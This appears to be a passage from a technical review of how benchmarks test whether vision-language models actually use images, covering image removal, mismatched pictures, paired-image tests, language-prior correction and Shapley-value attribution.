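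On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images, but these figures include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of the questions correctly with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Each question has five options, and subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the share it kept to 57%.

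When the image was removed, GPT-5.1 usually did worse if it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess than if it was just given the question. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model picks up hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if there were an image, though they have no direct evidence of this mechanism. A tester should therefore keep the prompt the same when removing the image.

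They also propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any compared model answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's score fell to 15.4%, which is below chance. The method probably removes too much. Three models guessing at random would eliminate 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of five-option questions, even if the wording contained no clues. The method also keeps only questions that every model got wrong from the text alone, so any remaining reliance on the text lowers the score.

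Whether a model refuses to answer without an image can depend on the type of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial questions without images but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Qwen3-VL-32B refused none of either type.

### A wrong image instead of no image

Exchanging the image can give a very different result from blanking it. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, showed models a black picture, a wrong picture from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) or a wrong picture from a different field. They counted how often a model answered as if the picture supported the question. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in %, before and after training it to decline such questions:

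| Picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, same field | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wrong, different field | 23.7 | 3.5 |

The true rates are probably lower, because the AI judge flagged too many answers. The scoring may explain part of the gap between black and wrong pictures, since an accurate description of the wrong picture does not count as a mirage. The training also made the model decline more questions that came with the right picture, 14.8% compared with 2.6% before.

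Another of their experiments shows why a black picture is a weak control. A version of the model trained to decline only when the picture was black declined every time it saw one, but it still answered 91.6% of the questions paired with a wrong picture. It had learned to recognise black images without learning to check whether an image fitted the question.

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to ordinary training. With answer A, image V and question Q, the best model that ignores the image has an average loss only slightly higher than the best model that uses it:

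loss without image − loss with image = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. It is close to zero if the question nearly determines the answer. Ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the model is not trained to decline in those cases.

Software can catch some of these cases before a user sees the answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models and reduced them to 7.5% by using CLIP to check whether the question matched the picture. This check can detect an irrelevant picture, but when the picture is relevant, it cannot show that the model used it to answer.

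### Two images that need opposite answers

A randomly chosen wrong image often leaves a question with no right answer. *NaturalBench* (2024) avoids this by pairing two photographs with two questions, so that each question has a different answer for each photograph. Its makers looked for pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP or BLIP-2 had mixed up. ChatGPT wrote questions to distinguish them, and two people had to agree on each answer. The English part has 7,600 combinations of image and question. These are some of the results, in %:

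| | Single answers | Both images right for a question | All four answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B (2023) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 83.2 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 |
| Humans | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 |

A model that ignores the image and always answers a question the same way gets 50% in the first column and 0 in the other two. The middle column is therefore the most direct check of whether the answers depend on the image. Models newer than o3 may have come closer to the human scores.

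A low score doesn't prove that a model ignored the pictures, because it may have processed both and missed the difference. This is more likely here because the pairs were chosen partly with CLIP, and many of the tested models, including LLaVA-1.5, use a CLIP image encoder.

Some models are also biased toward answering "yes" or "B". To remove the effect of this bias, *NaturalBench* adjusts the cut-off between the two answers for each group so that the model gives each answer twice. GPT-4o's score for getting all four answers right then rises from 40.5% to 75.6%. Like GroupMatch, this adjustment uses knowledge of the pairing that a normal user would not have. It also raises chance from 1/16 to 1/6, but when scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, GPT-4o still improves from 37 to 71. Its answer probabilities therefore reflected the images much better than its original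 answers did.

### Subtracting what the model expected anyway

A generative model may prefer a sentence because it fits the image or because it is a common sentence. In their work on language priors, Lin and colleagues separate the two by comparing the log-probability of the text t given the image i with its log-probability without the image:

corrected score = log P(t | i) − α log P(t)

The strength α runs from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). Suppose a picture shows something unusual:

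| | log P(t given i) | log P(t) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual true caption | −18 | −22 | +4 |
| Usual foil | −17 | −18 | +1 |

The foil has the higher raw score, −17 against −18. The caption has the larger difference, because the image makes the caption about 55 times as probable (e⁴) and the foil less than 3 times as probable (e¹). A partial correction also ranks the caption first if −18 + 22α is greater than −17 + 18α, so α must be above 0.25.

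With full correction, a model that ignores the image gives every sentence a score of zero, so accuracy clearly above chance is evidence that the image affected the answers. The table shows results (in %) for BLIP (2022). In the "noise" column, BLIP was given random noise instead of the photograph, so it had to rely on the text.

| Test | Chance | Noise | No correction | Full correction | Best α |
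|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 68.1 | 89.1 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 87.9 | 95.4 |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 20 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 44.5 | 99.5 |
| SugarCrepe, replace | 50 | 75.9 | 93.3 | 83.2 | 95.1 |
| SugarCrepe, swap | 50 | 77.1 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 92.4 |
| Winoground, text score | 25 | not given | 27.5 | 33.7 | 36.6 |

How much to correct for a model's preference for likely sentences depends on how the foils were made. Removing the preference lowers the score on ARO, where it helps the model reject absurd foils, and raises the score on Winoground, where the preference can only mislead. On SugarCrepe, a partial correction works best.

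Even for Winoground, the best α averaged 0.855 instead of 1. One reason may be that P(t) is only an estimate. Another is that full correction tends to favour rare sentences too much.

Choosing α by accuracy is therefore a poor way to check for grounding. On ARO's relations, this choice gives a score of 89.1%, barely above the 87.6% that BLIP reached with noise. The fully corrected score of 68.1% is lower but is better evidence that BLIP got some information from the photographs.

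The correction affects only choices between sentences, because when a model chooses between two images for one caption, P(t) is the same for both and cancels. For LLaVA-1.5, full correction raised the Winoground text score from 36.3 to 44.3 but left the image score at 37.0.

### Dividing the prediction among the inputs

Comparing accuracy with and without the image can fail when a model judges one sentence at a time. If a picture shows a dog and the foil mentions a cat, a good model rejects the foil, but it also does so when the picture is replaced with a black one. Its accuracy does not change, so the image seems not to matter. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) therefore measures how much each input contributes to a prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

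They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here, the players are the words and the patches of the image, and the payoff is the model's output, such as the probability that the caption fits. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added, taken over every possible order. For input j out of n,

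φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ val(S and j) − val(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and val(S) is the output when the model receives only the inputs in S.

Here is an example that treats the whole caption and the whole image as one input each:

| Visible | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Caption only | 0.30 |
| Image only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The caption adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, an average of 0.45. The image adds 0.10 if first and 0.60 if second, an average of 0.35. The two averages sum to the full rise of 0.80, of which the caption contributes 56%.

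MM-SHAP calculates a value for each word and patch, then adds up their sizes without regard to sign:

text share = Σ |φ| of the words / Σ |φ| of all inputs

Parcalabescu and Frank hide an input by replacing a word with a mask symbol or turning an image patch black. With 40 inputs, there are more than a trillion possible sets, so they estimate the values from 81 random sets.

On VALSE, models differed in whether they relied more on text or on images. The text share averaged 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT, and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF, a joint encoder from 2021. The shares did not correlate with accuracy.

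Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to four generative models with 7 billion parameters each. The models chose between caption and foil, and also explained their choice, either afterwards or by reasoning before they answered. These are the averages over VALSE and FOIL it!, in %:

| | Accuracy | Text share, answer | Text share, later explanation | Text share, prior reasoning |
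|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 83 | 88 | 71 | 64 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 85 | 96 | 85 | 75 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 79 | 91 | 87 | 84 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 88 | 87 | 85 | 84 |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that these models rely heavily on text. But the text includes the question, both sentences and the letters A and B, and the model cannot do the task without them. CLIP gets only a single sentence, so its 50.7% is not comparable. On an easier test with COCO captions, the four models were right 99% to 100% of the time, yet their text shares were 87% to 96%. Unless the wording alone was enough to pick the right answers, the models must have used the images for almost every item.

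BakLLaVA's image share rises from 12% for the answer to 29% for the later explanation, so the model seems to use the picture more when it justifies a choice than when it makes one. An explanation that mentions details of the picture is therefore weak evidence that the answer was based on them. The detailed descriptions of missing pictures in *Mirage* support the same conclusion.

### Using the image for the wrong thing

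A large image share does not mean that a model uses the image correctly. The ALBEF version trained to answer questions had an image share of about 38% on VALSE, but its pairwise accuracy was 50.7%, no better than guessing. LXMERT does much worse on VALSE's adversarial counting set than on small numbers, yet its text share is almost the same (46.4% and 47.3%). Parcalabescu and Frank see this stability as a strength, since they want to measure how much a model uses each input separately from whether it answers correctly. But it also means the share cannot distinguish a model that counts from one that looks at the objects and prefers a familiar number.

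Ignoring the signs also hides errors, because a word that moves the matching score in the wrong direction adds as much to the text share as one that moves it in the right direction. One foil in the same study mentions a keyboard where the picture shows a phone. The word "keyboard" correctly lowered the score of one ALBEF version but raised the scores of CLIP and LXMERT.

The result can also depend on how the tester removes an input. When LXMERT answered questions about pictures, its accuracy was 31% without the image and 8% without the text, which suggests that text matters much more. However, the text share measured with MM-SHAP is only 51.5%. Removing an image may also disturb a model in ways that have little to do with lost information. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA became severely overconfident when a written description replaced the picture. Adding an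 image generated from that same description partly corrected this.

For foil tests, the most serious problem is that a model may use the image to recognise the objects but not to check the changed word. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests something similar with 452 pictures edited to remove an essential part of an object. Nine recent models correctly reported the part as visible in 94.2% to 99.8% of the original pictures, but noticed that it was missing in only 39.6% to 70.1% of the edited ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score on the edited pictures, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9%. As with the altered animals in counting tests, a model can recognise the object and fill in the rest from memory. The problem is not universal. In *CDH-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 fell from 93.3% on ordinary pictures to 63.7% on pictures that defy common sense, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the pictures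 that defy common sense when answering yes-or-no questions.

Changing only the detail that the foil is about, such as the colour of a tin, is a better control than blanking the whole picture. Blanking would not reveal this fault, because the model does need the picture to recognise the object. When only the colour changes, the model's preference for "red" over "blue" should be stronger for the picture with the red tin than for the one with the blue tin, which is GroupMatch's condition in a different form.
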